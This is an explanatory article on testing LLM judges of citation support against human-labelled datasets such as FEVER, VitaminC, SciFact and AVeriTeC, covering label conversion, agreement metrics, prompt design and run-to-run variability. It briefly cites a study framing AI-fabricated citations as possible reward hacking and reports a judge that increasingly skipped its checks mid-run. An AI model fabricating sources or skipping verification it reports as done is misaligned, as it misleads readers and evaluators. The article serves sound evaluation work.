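# Using fact-verification datasets such as FEVER to check LLM judges of citation support

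## What a citation judge decides, and what FEVER contains

Many AI systems answer questions with citations, linking each sentence to a web page or document that is meant to support it. To check these citations, evaluators often give each sentence and its cited passage to a second language model, the judge, which decides whether the passage supports the sentence. They then publish the share of citations that the judge accepted as the system's "citation correctness". Judges make mistakes, so a careful evaluator first tests the judge on pairs of claims and passages that people have already labelled. One large source of such pairs is FEVER (Fact Extraction and VERification), a public dataset from 2018 that contains about 185,000 short claims with human verdicts on whether Wikipedia supports them.

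### The question put to the judge

Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, tested judges on a long report with deliberate errors. One sentence in the report describes the Taylor series as a finite sum of terms for approximating a function near a point, and cites an OpenStax calculus textbook. The textbook defines a Taylor series as an infinite sum.

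The judge receives the sentence, the web address and the text found there. It is instructed to check whether the sentence's specific facts, numbers and dates appear in that text and match it, and to watch for contradictions. It must return 1 if the text supports the facts, and 0 if the text contradicts them, omits them or leaves them unverifiable. The correct answer for the Taylor series sentence is 0.

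In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) gave their judge a more practical test, which was to put "according to the citation" in front of the statement and check whether the result is accurate. They used it at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly evaluation backed by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where competing systems search a collection of web passages and write cited answers. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) had used nearly the same wording with human annotators in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*. Both teams also allowed a middle verdict, partial support, for when the passage supports only part of a sentence. If the judge can only answer yes or no, partial support should count as no, because the passage has not established the whole claim.

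Four questions about a citation are easy to confuse: whether the source exists, whether it is on topic, whether it supports the claim, and whether the claim is true. A program can mostly settle whether a source exists by requesting its address. The OpenStax page passes that check, and it is on topic because it is about Taylor series. Systems do badly on support. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, scored cited reports from 14 models. For every frontier model, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of citations were on topic, but the judge found support for only 39 to 77% of citations, depending on the model. The team calls this last figure "factual accuracy", which could mislead readers because the judge checked whether the page supported each claim, not whether the claim was true.

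Prompts can also mix relevance with support. Leung and colleagues scored the two separately, but their relevance prompt also mentioned supporting information, and the models that drafted their labels disagreed most often about pages that were on topic but contradicted the claim.

Truth is the hardest of the four to keep out of the judge's decision. The Taylor series sentence is false as well as unsupported, so a judge with calculus in its training data could reject it without using the page. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an answer names Berlin as the capital of Germany and cites a document about Berlin's nightlife. The claim is true, but the judge should still reject the citation. Conversely, a system may accurately copy an error from a page, and then the judge should accept the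 citation even though the claim is false. Thakur and colleagues suspect that NIST's human annotators also relied on memory at times, marking full support for passages that contained nothing relevant.

Wallat and colleagues also distinguish citation correctness from citation faithfulness. A citation is correct if the passage supports the claim. To be faithful, it must also be the passage the model drew the claim from, not a matching source attached after the model answered from memory. A judge given only the claim and the passage can measure only correctness.

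### How FEVER's claims got their labels

Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018), in *FEVER*, built the dataset in two stages with a team of 50 annotators. In the writing stage, an annotator saw one sentence taken at random from the introductions of about 50,000 popular Wikipedia pages, and wrote short claims from it, each with a single piece of information about the page's subject. Beside the sentence stood the opening lines of the pages it linked to, so that claims could go a little beyond paraphrase. From a sentence about India's borders and the entry for China, for example, one annotator produced the claim that India shares a land border with the world's most populous country. (India has since overtaken China in population. The claim is now false, and the 2017 text still supports it.)

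The writers then altered their claims by rephrasing or negating them, swapping in something similar or dissimilar, or making them more specific or more general. For example, a similar swap turns "Barack Obama toured the UK" into "Barack Obama visited France", and negation turns it into a claim that Obama had never been to the UK. In trials, most writers struggled to negate a claim except by adding "not", so the team redesigned the interface to discourage this. The finished claims average 9.4 tokens (roughly words).

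In a separate labelling step, annotators knew which page a claim came from but not which sentence. They searched that page's introduction and the introductions of linked pages, could add any other Wikipedia page, and marked the sentences that justified their verdict. They were advised to spend no more than two or three minutes on each claim. They had to imagine having only the selected sentences and ask "do I have strong reason to believe the claim is true". If so, they labelled the claim *supported*. If the sentences gave stronger reason to believe the claim false, they labelled it *refuted*. They could use common sense but not their own knowledge of the subject. The detailed guidelines also use "stronger reason" for *supported*, which is a weaker requirement than "strong reason". Neither wording requires proof, so a judge whose prompt insists on an explicit statement will disagree with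 some labels for that reason alone.

In an example from Thorne and colleagues, the claim that the Rodney King riots happened in the most populous US county needs two sentences to support it. One places the riots in Los Angeles County, and the other, from the county's own page, states that it is the most populous in the country. About 17% of FEVER's claims need more than one sentence as evidence, and about 12% need sentences from more than one page.

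"Schindler's List received no awards" is refuted, by a sentence that credits the film with seven Academy Awards.

"Shakira is Canadian" gets the remaining label, *not enough information*. Wikipedia describes Shakira as a Colombian singer, but a person can hold two citizenships, so the team advised annotators to use this label for such claims unless they found more explicit evidence, such as a refusal of Canadian citizenship. Many readers would take the Wikipedia description alone as a refutation.

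Strictly, *not enough information* means that nothing in Wikipedia settles the claim, so the label describes the whole encyclopedia rather than one passage. FEVER therefore attaches no evidence sentences to these claims, and anyone who wants to show them to a judge has to find a passage for each. Thorne and colleagues deliberately avoided the labels "true" and "false" because they did not regard Wikipedia as the only source worth checking. That choice suits citation work, where a judge also decides what a given text supports.

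For citation support, *refuted* and *not enough information* both count as "not supported", but it is still useful to record them separately. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had GPT-5-mini write encyclopedia articles from memory, then used a judge with three similar labels to check the claims against Wikipedia. On subjects that Wikipedia covers, the judge labelled 68.4% of the claims as supported, 1.2% as refuted and 30.5% as having insufficient evidence. Those claims carried no citations, so the proportions may not hold for cited answers, but they suggest that a judge that detects contradictions but not missing evidence would fail on the more common problem.

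FEVER's labels contain errors. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018), in *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task*, found some of them while collecting further evidence for the test claims. Annotators still agreed fairly well overall. Five people independently labelled 7,506 of the claims, with a Fleiss's kappa (a chance-corrected measure of agreement for more than two people) of 0.68.

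### Why evaluators want a control

The direct way to test a judge is to have people label a sample of the citations it will score, but this is expensive. At TREC in 2024, there were 45 submissions, and a system could cite up to 20 passages for each sentence, most of them 500 to 1,000 characters long. NIST's annotators made about 10,900 judgements. Because of budget limits, they covered 36 topics and read only the first passage cited for each sentence. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports the same restriction to the first citation in 2025. When a developer changes a system, it also writes new sentences that nobody has labelled yet.

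A judge's verdicts alone don't show how often it is wrong. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge that accepts everything, and so reports 100% whatever the true share of supported citations is. Scores from more realistic judges are ambiguous too. A reported 70% could come from a perfect judge and a system with 70% of its citations supported, or from a system with 50% supported and a judge that accepts 90% of the supported citations and half of the unsupported ones.

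Nor is it safe to ask a second model. Thakur and colleagues took 537 pairs on which GPT-4o and the NIST annotators had disagreed and gave them to another model, Llama 3.1 405B, and to an independent person. On the pairs that NIST had labelled without seeing GPT-4o's answers, Llama's agreement with GPT-4o, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.60, and the independent person's was 0.29. Two models may agree because they share a habit. (The independent person agreed even less with NIST's annotators, at −0.03, so fresh human labels need checking as well.)

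With FEVER the labels already exist, in quantity, and neither the judge nor the system under test had any part in making them.

### Agreement rate, sensitivity, specificity and kappa

Suppose an evaluator runs a judge on 300 FEVER pairs, 100 for each label, and merges "Refuted" and "NotEnoughInfo" into "not supported". The counts below are invented.

| Gold label (the human verdict) | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
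|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Not supported | 30 | 170 | 200 |
| Total | 120 | 180 | 300 |

The **agreement rate** is the share of pairs on which judge and label coincide: (90 + 170) / 300, or 86.7%.

**Sensitivity** is the share of supported claims that the judge accepts, 90 out of 100, or 90%. Some papers call it recall.

**Specificity** is the share of unsupported claims that the judge rejects, here 170 out of 200, or 85%. The other 15% is the false acceptance rate, which Leung and colleagues call the false positive rate. Balanced accuracy is the mean of sensitivity and specificity, here 87.5%.

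**Cohen's kappa** corrects the agreement rate for luck. The judge accepts 40% of the pairs and the labels mark a third of them as supported. If the judge handed out its verdicts at random in those proportions, judge and label would coincide on "supported" for 0.40 × 0.333 = 13.3% of pairs and on "not supported" for 0.60 × 0.667 = 40%, which makes 53.3% in all. Kappa is the agreement above that level, divided by the most there could be:

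κ = (0.867 − 0.533) / (1 − 0.533) = 0.71

A value of 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.

The correction matters because a useless judge can have a high agreement rate. On these 300 pairs, a judge that rejects everything agrees with the labels 66.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0. A similar problem arose in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), which studied whether cited works exist. Its checking pipeline matched hand labels on 48 of 50 citations (96%), passing a 90% threshold set in advance. But 44 of the 50 citations were real, so a rule that called every citation real would have reached 88%. The study reports this and adds a second check on 150 citations that include more fabrications. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a judge graded how well quotations supported clinical claims. One annotator agreed with it on only 91.4% of 70 pairs, but the sample was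 spread over three verdicts and kappa was 0.86.

Many papers instead report F1, the harmonic mean of sensitivity and precision (the share of accepted claims that really are supported). In the table, precision is 90 / 120, or 75%, and F1 is 0.82. F1 depends on the share of pairs that are positive. In the benchmark of Leung and colleagues, 79.3% of citations were on topic, so a judge that accepted everything would have an F1 of 0.88 for relevance, and the best judge's 0.908 is only a small gain. Only 18.4% of the citations supported their claims, so accepting everything would give an F1 of 0.31 for support, and the best judge's 0.750 is a much larger gain, even though it is lower than 0.908. Sensitivity and specificity do not change just because the share of supported pairs does, though they do depend on how hard the pairs are.

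### What "calibrating" a judge means

Writers use "calibration" for two activities, one of which is measuring how often the judge errs. Onweller and colleagues call their judge calibrated because people reviewed 50 to 100 of its verdicts, which is a loose use of the term.

The other is to adjust the evaluation in response. If a judge returns a score rather than a verdict, the evaluator can change the cut-off above which a citation counts as supported. A higher cut-off accepts fewer bad citations but rejects more good ones. The evaluator can also leave the verdicts alone and correct the overall result. Lee and colleagues estimate sensitivity and specificity on a set of human-labelled examples, their "calibration dataset", and use them to correct the share that the judge reported. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that this correction depends heavily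 on the quality of the judge, and that using one set of error rates for two models can make the worse one rank higher.

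## Choosing a dataset and building the control set

FEVER is one of several public datasets that pair claims with human verdicts, and others fit some kinds of citation better. A good score on a control set is reassuring only if the pairs resemble the citations the judge will later check. Evaluators should compare where each dataset's evidence comes from, who wrote the claims and why, and which labels the annotators could choose. They should also compare what the judge reads when the correct answer is "not supported", because that passage strongly affects how hard the test is.

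### Datasets with invented claims

Like FEVER, two later datasets pair invented claims with Wikipedia text, but they make the judge's task harder.

*The Second Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER2.0) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2019) describes a contest in which teams wrote claims to defeat existing fact-checking systems. Each team could submit up to 1,000 claims, split equally among the three labels. One team replaced dates such as "in 2001" with "4 years before 2005". Another wrote claims that require a chain of comparisons between the sizes of regions. The organisers found that only 65 to 85% of each qualifying team's claims were grammatical, correctly labelled and within the guidelines, so an evaluator should use only those. Some claims leave out names that a search would need, which does not make them harder for a judge that already has the passage. Some types of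 claim are also scarce, with 94 altered dates but only 9 paraphrases in the published results. FEVER 2.0 is therefore more useful as a small extra test of dates and multi-step reasoning than as the main control set.

Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021), in *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*, started from edits to Wikipedia. Their annotators read a sentence before and after an edit that changed a fact and, where possible, wrote one claim that only the old version supports and another that only the new version supports. For example, one edit raised the Prius family's worldwide sales from 4.7 million to 5.264 million, so only the new sentence supports a claim that sales are above 5 million. The dataset, VitaminC, has about 326,000 pairs from real edits and 163,000 from edits that annotators made up, mostly to sentences from FEVER. Every negative comes with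 a passage about the right subject, in nearly the same words as a passage that does support the claim, so VitaminC is also useful for detecting judges that ignore the passage. Its weaknesses are that the passages are single sentences and that the real edits mostly concern figures and other facts that change often.

### Datasets with claims from real writing

*Fact or Fiction* (Wadden, Lin and colleagues, 2020) introduces SciFact, a dataset built from sentences in journal articles that cite other papers. Annotators turned each sentence into short claims without seeing the cited paper's abstract. Other annotators then compared each claim with that abstract, and found evidence for or against it in 63% of cases. In the rest, a scientist had cited a relevant paper whose abstract does not settle the claim, which closely resembles an unsupported citation from an AI system. The full paper may still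 support the claim, so the label is valid only if the judge reads the abstract alone. Scientists seldom cite a paper for something it contradicts, so an expert created the refuted claims by negating existing ones, which makes them less natural. The dataset is also small, with 556 supported claims, 516 without enough information and 337 refuted.

*AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) contains 4,568 claims that 50 fact-checking organisations investigated. Annotators broke each claim into questions, usually two or three, and answered them from web pages. A different annotator then gave a verdict from the questions and answers alone. People really made these claims, and the evidence comes from the open web, but the data differs from citations in several ways. Journalists mostly investigate doubtful claims, so 61% of the claims in the development set are refuted and only 7% lack evidence.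 The verdict also depends on all the answers together, so there may be no single page that supports the claim. A fourth label covers conflicting evidence and "cherry-picking", meaning claims that are technically true but misleading. A page can support such a claim word for word, so it is safer to leave out claims with this label than to count them as negatives.

Anyone who shows the judge AVeriTeC's web pages instead of the annotators' answers should first read some of the page text. Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues (*The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*, 2024) released an average of 955 web documents per claim, including the ones the annotators had used. One team found that for 297 of the 500 development claims, the software had incorrectly extracted the text of at least one of the annotators' documents. A judge is right to reject a claim if it does so because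 the page text is missing.

### Collections of model output

The test cases closest to real citations are model-written sentences paired with documents that people have checked them against. For *MiniCheck*, Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024) merged ten datasets of roughly this kind into LLM-AggreFact. Models wrote nearly all its claims, and nobody planted the errors. Its only labels are supported and unsupported, so an evaluator cannot separate contradictions from missing evidence, though Tang and colleagues note that contradictions are rare in the collection. The parts useful for citations include ClaimVerify, which has sentences from AI search engines, and WiCE, which has human-written Wikipedia sentences and the sources they cite. The summaries of news articles and meetings are less relevant. Li, Yue and colleagues (2024) offer another benchmark, *AttributionBench*, for models that check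 whether references support statements, but caution that their findings may depend on the datasets they chose.

Model output needs more cleaning than FEVER. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) drew examples from an expanded LLM-AggreFact, SciFact and two other datasets. They discarded about 42% because a language model rated the statement, read without its context, as ambiguous or impossible to verify. One such statement was "This is not considered overpopulation", which nobody can check without knowing what "this" is. They removed another 3% because the statement nearly copied the document. FEVER's guidelines required writers to name the subject of each claim, so claims that depend on missing context are much less common there.

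The model that wrote the answers may also be related to the judge. In *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* (2023), one test set came from New Bing, which ran on GPT-4. GPT-4 was also the most accurate judge on that set, and the paper acknowledges that this relationship may have biased the result.

| Dataset | Source text | Claims | Labels | What the judge reads in a negative |
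|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | Introductions of Wikipedia pages | Short inventions by annotators | Supported, refuted, not enough information | Contradicting sentences if refuted; otherwise the evaluator must find a passage |
| FEVER 2.0 | Same as FEVER | Inventions meant to defeat fact-checking systems | Same as FEVER | Same as FEVER |
| VitaminC | Wikipedia sentences before and after an edit | Inventions that fit one version | Same as FEVER | The other version of the sentence |
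| SciFact | Abstracts, mostly biomedical | Short versions of sentences with citations | Same as FEVER | The abstract of the cited paper |
| AVeriTeC | Web pages | Public claims that journalists checked | FEVER's three, plus conflicting evidence or cherry-picking | Answers from one or more web pages |
| LLM-AggreFact | News, dialogue, web text, Wikipedia and more | Mostly sentences from models | Supported, unsupported | The document that the annotators read |

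### Matching the dataset to the citations

For citations to an encyclopedia, FEVER is the natural choice, with VitaminC for harder negatives and WiCE for longer and less tidy sentences.

For scientific citations, SciFact is the best starting point because its pairs come from real citations. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) lists two newer options: SciFact-Open, which draws on a wider literature, and CliniFact, which covers claims from clinical research. Performance on one scientific dataset may not predict performance on another. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best system on SciFact had an average F1 of 0.70 across the labels there, but only about 0.31 on ClimateCheck, which compares social media posts about climate with scientific abstracts. The systems also had to find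 their own evidence, so poor judgement of the evidence doesn't explain the whole drop.

The search-engine parts of LLM-AggreFact are the closest match for web citations, and AVeriTeC can add the kind of claims that circulate in public. FEVER is still worth running alongside them because its development and test sets each have 3,333 claims per label, more than SciFact has in total, and its three labels help explain a judge's errors. A sensible plan is to use FEVER for most of the control set and a smaller dataset from the target domain as a second test, and to report the two results separately.

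### From three labels to two

*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) adapted FEVER to citations by treating each claim as a statement that needs a citation and having models supply one, which tests the models' ability to cite. To test a judge, the evaluator must also choose the passage in advance, so that each item consists of a claim, a passage and a gold label.

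The gold label merges "refuted" and "not enough information" into "not supported", as Seo and colleagues do. Merging them also settles some arguments about FEVER's labels. For example, people may disagree about whether describing Shakira as Colombian refutes the claim that she is Canadian, but the description clearly does not support that claim.

Evaluators should nevertheless keep the original label in a separate column, because they can't tell from the merged labels which kind of unsupported claim a judge misses. The invented judge with 85% specificity wrongly accepted 30 claims. If all 30 were among the 100 claims without enough information, it caught every contradiction but only 70% of the cases where the evidence was missing. With the mixture that Saeed and Razniewski found, about 25 cases of missing evidence for each contradiction, the same judge would reject only about 71% of unsupported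 claims.

### Finding a passage for "not enough information"

FEVER has no evidence sentences for claims labeled NotEnoughInfo, and the FEVER 2.0 rules, described in *Adversarial attacks against Fact Extraction and VERification* (2019), do not require any either. The evaluator therefore has to supply a passage for each of these claims. The passage can come from a random page, the page about the claim's subject, or the top search result.

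Pairing a claim with a random page makes the test too easy. If the claim is that Shakira is Canadian and the passage is about Schindler's List, the judge can reject the pair by recognising that the passage is irrelevant, without considering what it says about anyone's citizenship.

The subject's own page is harder for the judge, because the names match and the judge has to notice that a particular fact is missing. The label is also most likely to be correct for this page, since the annotators were shown its introduction when they decided the evidence was insufficient. The page is usually easy to find by its title, although some names are ambiguous.

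The top search result is the most realistic, because many systems find their citations by searching for text that resembles the question or the answer. Its difficulty varies, since the search may return the subject's own page or another page that happens to share some words with the claim. In a simple word-matching search by Thorne and colleagues, the first page contained all the necessary evidence for only 25% of the claims that had any. Better search tools may find a supporting passage that the annotators missed. The judge would be right to accept it, but the control set would count this as an error, so someone should read the pairs of this kind that the judge accepts.

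Thorne and colleagues measured part of this difference when they trained classifiers. For claims without evidence, they used either a random Wikipedia sentence or a sentence from the page that their search ranked first. All other claims came with the correct evidence. Their better classifier was right 88.0% of the time with random sentences and 80.8% with sentences from the top-ranked page. Only a third of the claims had a substitute sentence, so the gap on those claims could be around 20 percentage points, though this is a rough estimate because the classifier was trained separately for each type of sentence. Easy negatives also do harm when used to set a judge's threshold. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that a threshold set on easy negatives missed most of the harder ones.

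A reasonable mixture would be mostly own-page passages, some top search results, and a few random pages to confirm that the judge works at all. The evaluator should record the source of each passage to calculate specificity for each kind.

Whatever the source, the text should come from the introductions of the June 2017 versions of Wikipedia pages, because the annotators searched those. The rest of the article, or today's version of it, may contain the missing fact.

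### Evidence sentences or a whole page

For supported and refuted claims, the evaluator can show the judge either the sentences the annotators marked or the whole introduction. With the sentences alone, most errors come from misreading them. With the whole introduction, the judge must also find the relevant part, as it must when a citation points to a long web page. The better classifier of Thorne and colleagues lost 17 percentage points when it received whole documents. Current models are far stronger than that 2018 classifier, so their loss may be much smaller, and running the same claims both ways is an easy way to measure it.

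The evidence should have the same format for all labels. If supported claims come with one sentence and claims without enough information come with a full page, the evaluator cannot tell whether the judge's errors are due to missing evidence or to the length of the text.

Isolated sentences also need the title of their page. The evidence against "Schindler's List received no awards" begins with "It", and without the title, "it" could refer to any film. FEVER's annotators could use the title to resolve such references.

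Goo and colleagues warn against cutting long passages after a fixed number of words, because the cut may remove the supporting sentence. They report that such cuts raise the apparent rate of unsupported citations severalfold. They have the judge read long passages in overlapping sections instead.

When a claim needs evidence from two pages, the evaluator can join the sentences from both if the judge will receive several cited passages together in real use. If it will receive one passage at a time, these claims are better left out. The evaluator can also remove one of the necessary sentences and treat the result as a hard negative. Tang and colleagues did something similar to create training data, and used GPT-4 to check that the remaining facts no longer supported the claim. Pairs made this way no longer have a label from a person, so they should stay separate from the main control set.

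### Three claims converted

The table shows one FEVER claim of each kind after conversion, with the evidence shortened. Page titles are in italics.

| Claim | Original label | Passage for the judge | Gold label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Rodney King riots took place in the most populous US county. | Supported | *Los Angeles Riots*: The riots occurred in Los Angeles County. *Los Angeles County*: It is the most populous county in the country. | Supported |
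| Schindler's List received no awards. | Refuted | *Schindler's List*: It received seven Academy Awards. | Not supported |
| Shakira is Canadian. | Not enough information | *Shakira*: Shakira is a Colombian singer and songwriter. | Not supported |

For the claim about the riots, FEVER identifies the two evidence sentences, and the evaluator looks up their text and joins them. If the judge saw only the first sentence, the correct answer would change to "not supported", but the judge might still accept the claim if its training data covered the relevant American geography.

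The claim about Schindler's List needs only one sentence and its page title. The claim about Shakira has no evidence to look up, so the evaluator adds the opening of her page and records that choice.

### Balance and sample size

In FEVER's training set, 55% of claims are labeled supported, while the development and test sets have equal numbers of all three labels. Merging "refuted" and "not enough info" into one negative label therefore gives those two sets twice as many negative claims as supported ones. Seo and colleagues instead use equal numbers of supported and negative claims after merging.

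The balance of positives and negatives does not bias sensitivity or specificity, but it does change the agreement rate. A judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity agrees with the labels 80% of the time on a set with equal numbers of each, but about 77% of the time on a set with twice as many negatives as positives. Agreement rates from sets with different balances are therefore not comparable.

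The number of pairs in each group determines how precisely the evaluator knows each rate. Suppose a judge rejects 90 of 100 negatives. Its specificity on that sample is 90%, but another 100 negatives would probably give a slightly different figure. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express this uncertainty for a proportion, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of pairs, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.9, the interval runs from about 83% to 94% for 100 negatives, 87% to 93% for 400, and 88% to 92% for 1,000. Halving the width takes about four times as many pairs.

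The same calculation applies to each original label. If only 50 of the negatives lack enough information and the judge rejects 45 of them, the interval for that group runs from 79% to 96%, however large the rest of the set is. A set of 400 supported claims, 200 refuted claims and 200 without enough information would be a good default. If missing evidence is the main concern, the last group should be larger.

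The formula assumes that the pairs are independent, but FEVER's writers often produced several claims from one sentence, and VitaminC has about three pairs for each real edit. A judge that misreads one of these related pairs may well misread the others, so the true uncertainty is larger than the formula gives. Taking only one claim per page, or one pair per edit, largely avoids this problem.

### Separate pairs for choosing the prompt

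Evaluators usually try several prompts and keep the one that works best. They need to measure its error rates on pairs that weren't used to choose it, because its winning score will be partly due to luck. If ten prompts all had a true specificity of 90% and each were tested on a different set of 100 negatives, the best would score about 94% on average. The overestimate is usually smaller when the prompts are tested on the same set, because they tend to fail on the same pairs.

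FEVER makes it easy to choose a prompt and measure the judge on separate data. Thorne and colleagues put each Wikipedia page used for writing claims in only one split, so an evaluator can choose the prompt on the development set and measure the judge once on the test set. Schuster and colleagues kept VitaminC's splits consistent with FEVER's where the articles overlap, so the two datasets can be combined. AVeriTeC's organisers keep its test labels hidden, so an evaluator has only the training and development sets for both choosing the prompt and measuring the judge. Any worked examples in the prompt must also come from outside the split used for measurement.

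Goo and colleagues followed this approach with SciFact, but their paper is inconsistent about which pairs were held out. They describe using 802 pairs only to choose the prompt and another 208 as the test set, on which their chosen judge had a sensitivity of 0.90. Yet the abstract gives the figure from the 802 pairs, 0.94, and calls it "held out". If they did use those pairs to choose the prompt, 0.90 is the safer number to quote.

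## Running the judge on the control set and reading its agreement rate

Running the judge on the control set is easy, since a program can compare each verdict with the gold label. The agreement rate is harder to interpret because it depends on the prompt, the software that processes the replies and the mix of labels in the control set, as well as on the model.

### Writing the prompt

The prompt has to specify what information the judge may use, how much of the claim the passage must establish, and what to answer if the passage doesn't address the claim.

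*An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* prompts three language models to use only the supplied evidence and to look closely at numbers, units, experimental conditions, comparisons and qualifiers such as "approximately". These details are easy to miss when a passage otherwise matches the claim.

Saeed and Razniewski let their judge answer "supported" only if the evidence states the claim or the claim follows directly from it. If the evidence covers only part of the claim, the judge must answer "insufficient", their label for "not enough information". This rule suits citation work, where partial support counts as no support. It may be slightly stricter than FEVER's guidelines, which do not ask for proof.

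Under their rule, missing evidence never refutes a claim. For a claim that a school was founded in 1920, the answer is "refuted" if the evidence gives 1850, and "insufficient" if the evidence covers only the school's location in Paris and its art programmes. The prompt includes both cases as worked examples. As a safeguard, the software also changed "refuted" to "insufficient" whenever the judge's explanation contained a phrase such as "does not mention". This affected 2.3% of the "refuted" answers.

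Some sources neither support nor contradict the claim that cites them. If a judge labels such a source as contradicting the claim, the citation score doesn't change, because the citation should be rejected either way, but the record of why citations fail becomes less accurate. Labeling the source as support is a much worse mistake, and an easy one to make when a plausible claim cites a page on the right subject. The prompt should therefore mention sources that neither support nor contradict the claim, even if the judge can answer only yes or no.

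A prompt along these lines covers all three points:

> Decide whether the passage supports the claim. Use only the passage, even if you know more about the subject. Answer "supported" if the passage states or directly implies every part of the claim. Answer "refuted" if the passage contains a statement that cannot be true together with the claim. In all other cases answer "not enough information", including when the passage covers only part of the claim or none of it. Check names, numbers, dates and qualifiers. Give your reasons first and your answer last.

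Saeed and Razniewski also had a person review 99 of the judge's verdicts, 33 of each kind. The reviewer agreed with 29 of the acceptances, 27 of the refutations and 31 of the "insufficient" verdicts. The paper reports that the reviewer considered only 24 of the 99 claims refuted, which conflicts with the 27 agreed refutations. Because the sample was drawn by verdict, 29 out of 33 estimates the precision of the judge's acceptances, but not the share of unsupported claims it accepts. A control set starts from the gold labels, so it gives sensitivity and specificity directly. Its annotators also never saw the judge's verdict, whereas this reviewer did and may have been influenced by it.

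### Keeping the set-up of the real evaluation

Error rates measured with one prompt do not apply to the same model with another. Goo and colleagues tried two prompts with AttrScore-3B, a small model trained to check attributions:

| Prompt | Pairs from SciFact | Sensitivity | Specificity | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted | 208 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Alternative | 208 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.33 |
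| Adopted | 802 | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Alternative | 802 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

On the 208 pairs, the adopted prompt raised sensitivity by 24 percentage points and lowered specificity by 15. Its kappa was higher than the alternative's on the smaller set but lower on the larger one, so an evaluator who had only the smaller set and chose by kappa would have picked the prompt that did worse on the larger one.

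The control run should also use the same model version, passage truncation, reply length limit and verdict-extraction program as the real evaluation. If the real evaluation sends several claims in one request, the control run should too. When the program cannot read a reply, the evaluator can ask again, count it as a rejection or leave it out, but must do the same in both runs and report how many such replies there were.

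A judge's verdicts can change between runs even when every setting stays fixed. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) ran a fact-checking system twice on the same 293 claims from FEVER, FEVER 2.0 and AVeriTeC. The judge received identical requests, with a fixed random seed and temperature zero (the setting meant to remove randomness), but changed 20 verdicts. Seven correct verdicts became wrong and four wrong ones became correct, so the number of correct verdicts fell only from 215 to 212, and most of the changes would not have been visible from the agreement rate alone. The team suspects that the server's reuse of stored computations contributed, but did not establish the cause. Running the control set twice and comparing the verdicts item by item shows how often a given judge changes its verdicts.

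A judge's verdicts can also drift during a long evaluation. The judge in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* searched the web to decide whether cited works exist, and examined 31,980 citations. It called 37% of the first 16,500 fabricated, then 49% of the next 7,500 and 50% of the rest, although the mix of material hardly changed. During the middle 7,500, the share of citations it judged without checking rose from 1.6% to 12.9%. That share later fell back, but the judge still called about half of the remaining citations fabricated.

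Failed web searches can't affect a judge that reads only a supplied passage, but the company that hosts the model may still change it. Evaluators can guard against this by using a dated version of the model and mixing some control pairs into the start, middle and end of the run.

### Ten judges with the same evidence

Pavlíček and colleagues wanted to know whether their system's errors came from searching for evidence or from judging it. In one experiment, they collected passages for each of the 293 claims and gave the same passages to ten language models. The passages came from small stores that held only text chosen through the datasets' annotations, so the models probably had the right evidence in most cases, though the team did not confirm this for each claim.

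In the table, an abstention is a final answer of "not enough information" for a claim whose label is supported or refuted. There are 215 such claims. The team counted failed replies, which the system could not use, as errors.

| Judge (billions of parameters) | FEVER, 100 claims | FEVER 2.0, 93 claims | AVeriTeC, 100 claims | Abstentions, of 215 | Failed replies, of 293 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
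| Qwen 3.5 (9) | 80.0% | 74.2% | 72.0% | 17 | 8 |
| Qwen 3.8 (27) | 83.0% | 78.5% | 68.0% | 37 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.5 (122) | 84.0% | 74.2% | 66.0% | 28 | 11 |
| Gemma 4 (31) | 80.0% | 79.6% | 60.0% | 50 | 2 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 (24) | 80.0% | 62.4% | 64.0% | 44 | 0 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning (30) | 72.0% | 60.2% | 53.0% | 82 | 0 |
| Phi-4 (14) | 80.0% | 64.5% | 56.0% | 60 | 0 |
| gpt-oss (20) | 85.0% | 78.5% | 60.0% | 43 | 13 |
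| Muse Glimmer (30) | 81.0% | 72.0% | 54.0% | 75 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32) | 82.0% | 73.1% | 48.0% | 40 | 22 |

On FEVER, nine of the ten judges scored between 80 and 85%. With 100 claims, the 95% interval around 85% runs from about 77 to 91%, so these results are too imprecise to rank the nine. The uncertainty is larger than this interval suggests because the claims form only 43 groups of closely related statements.

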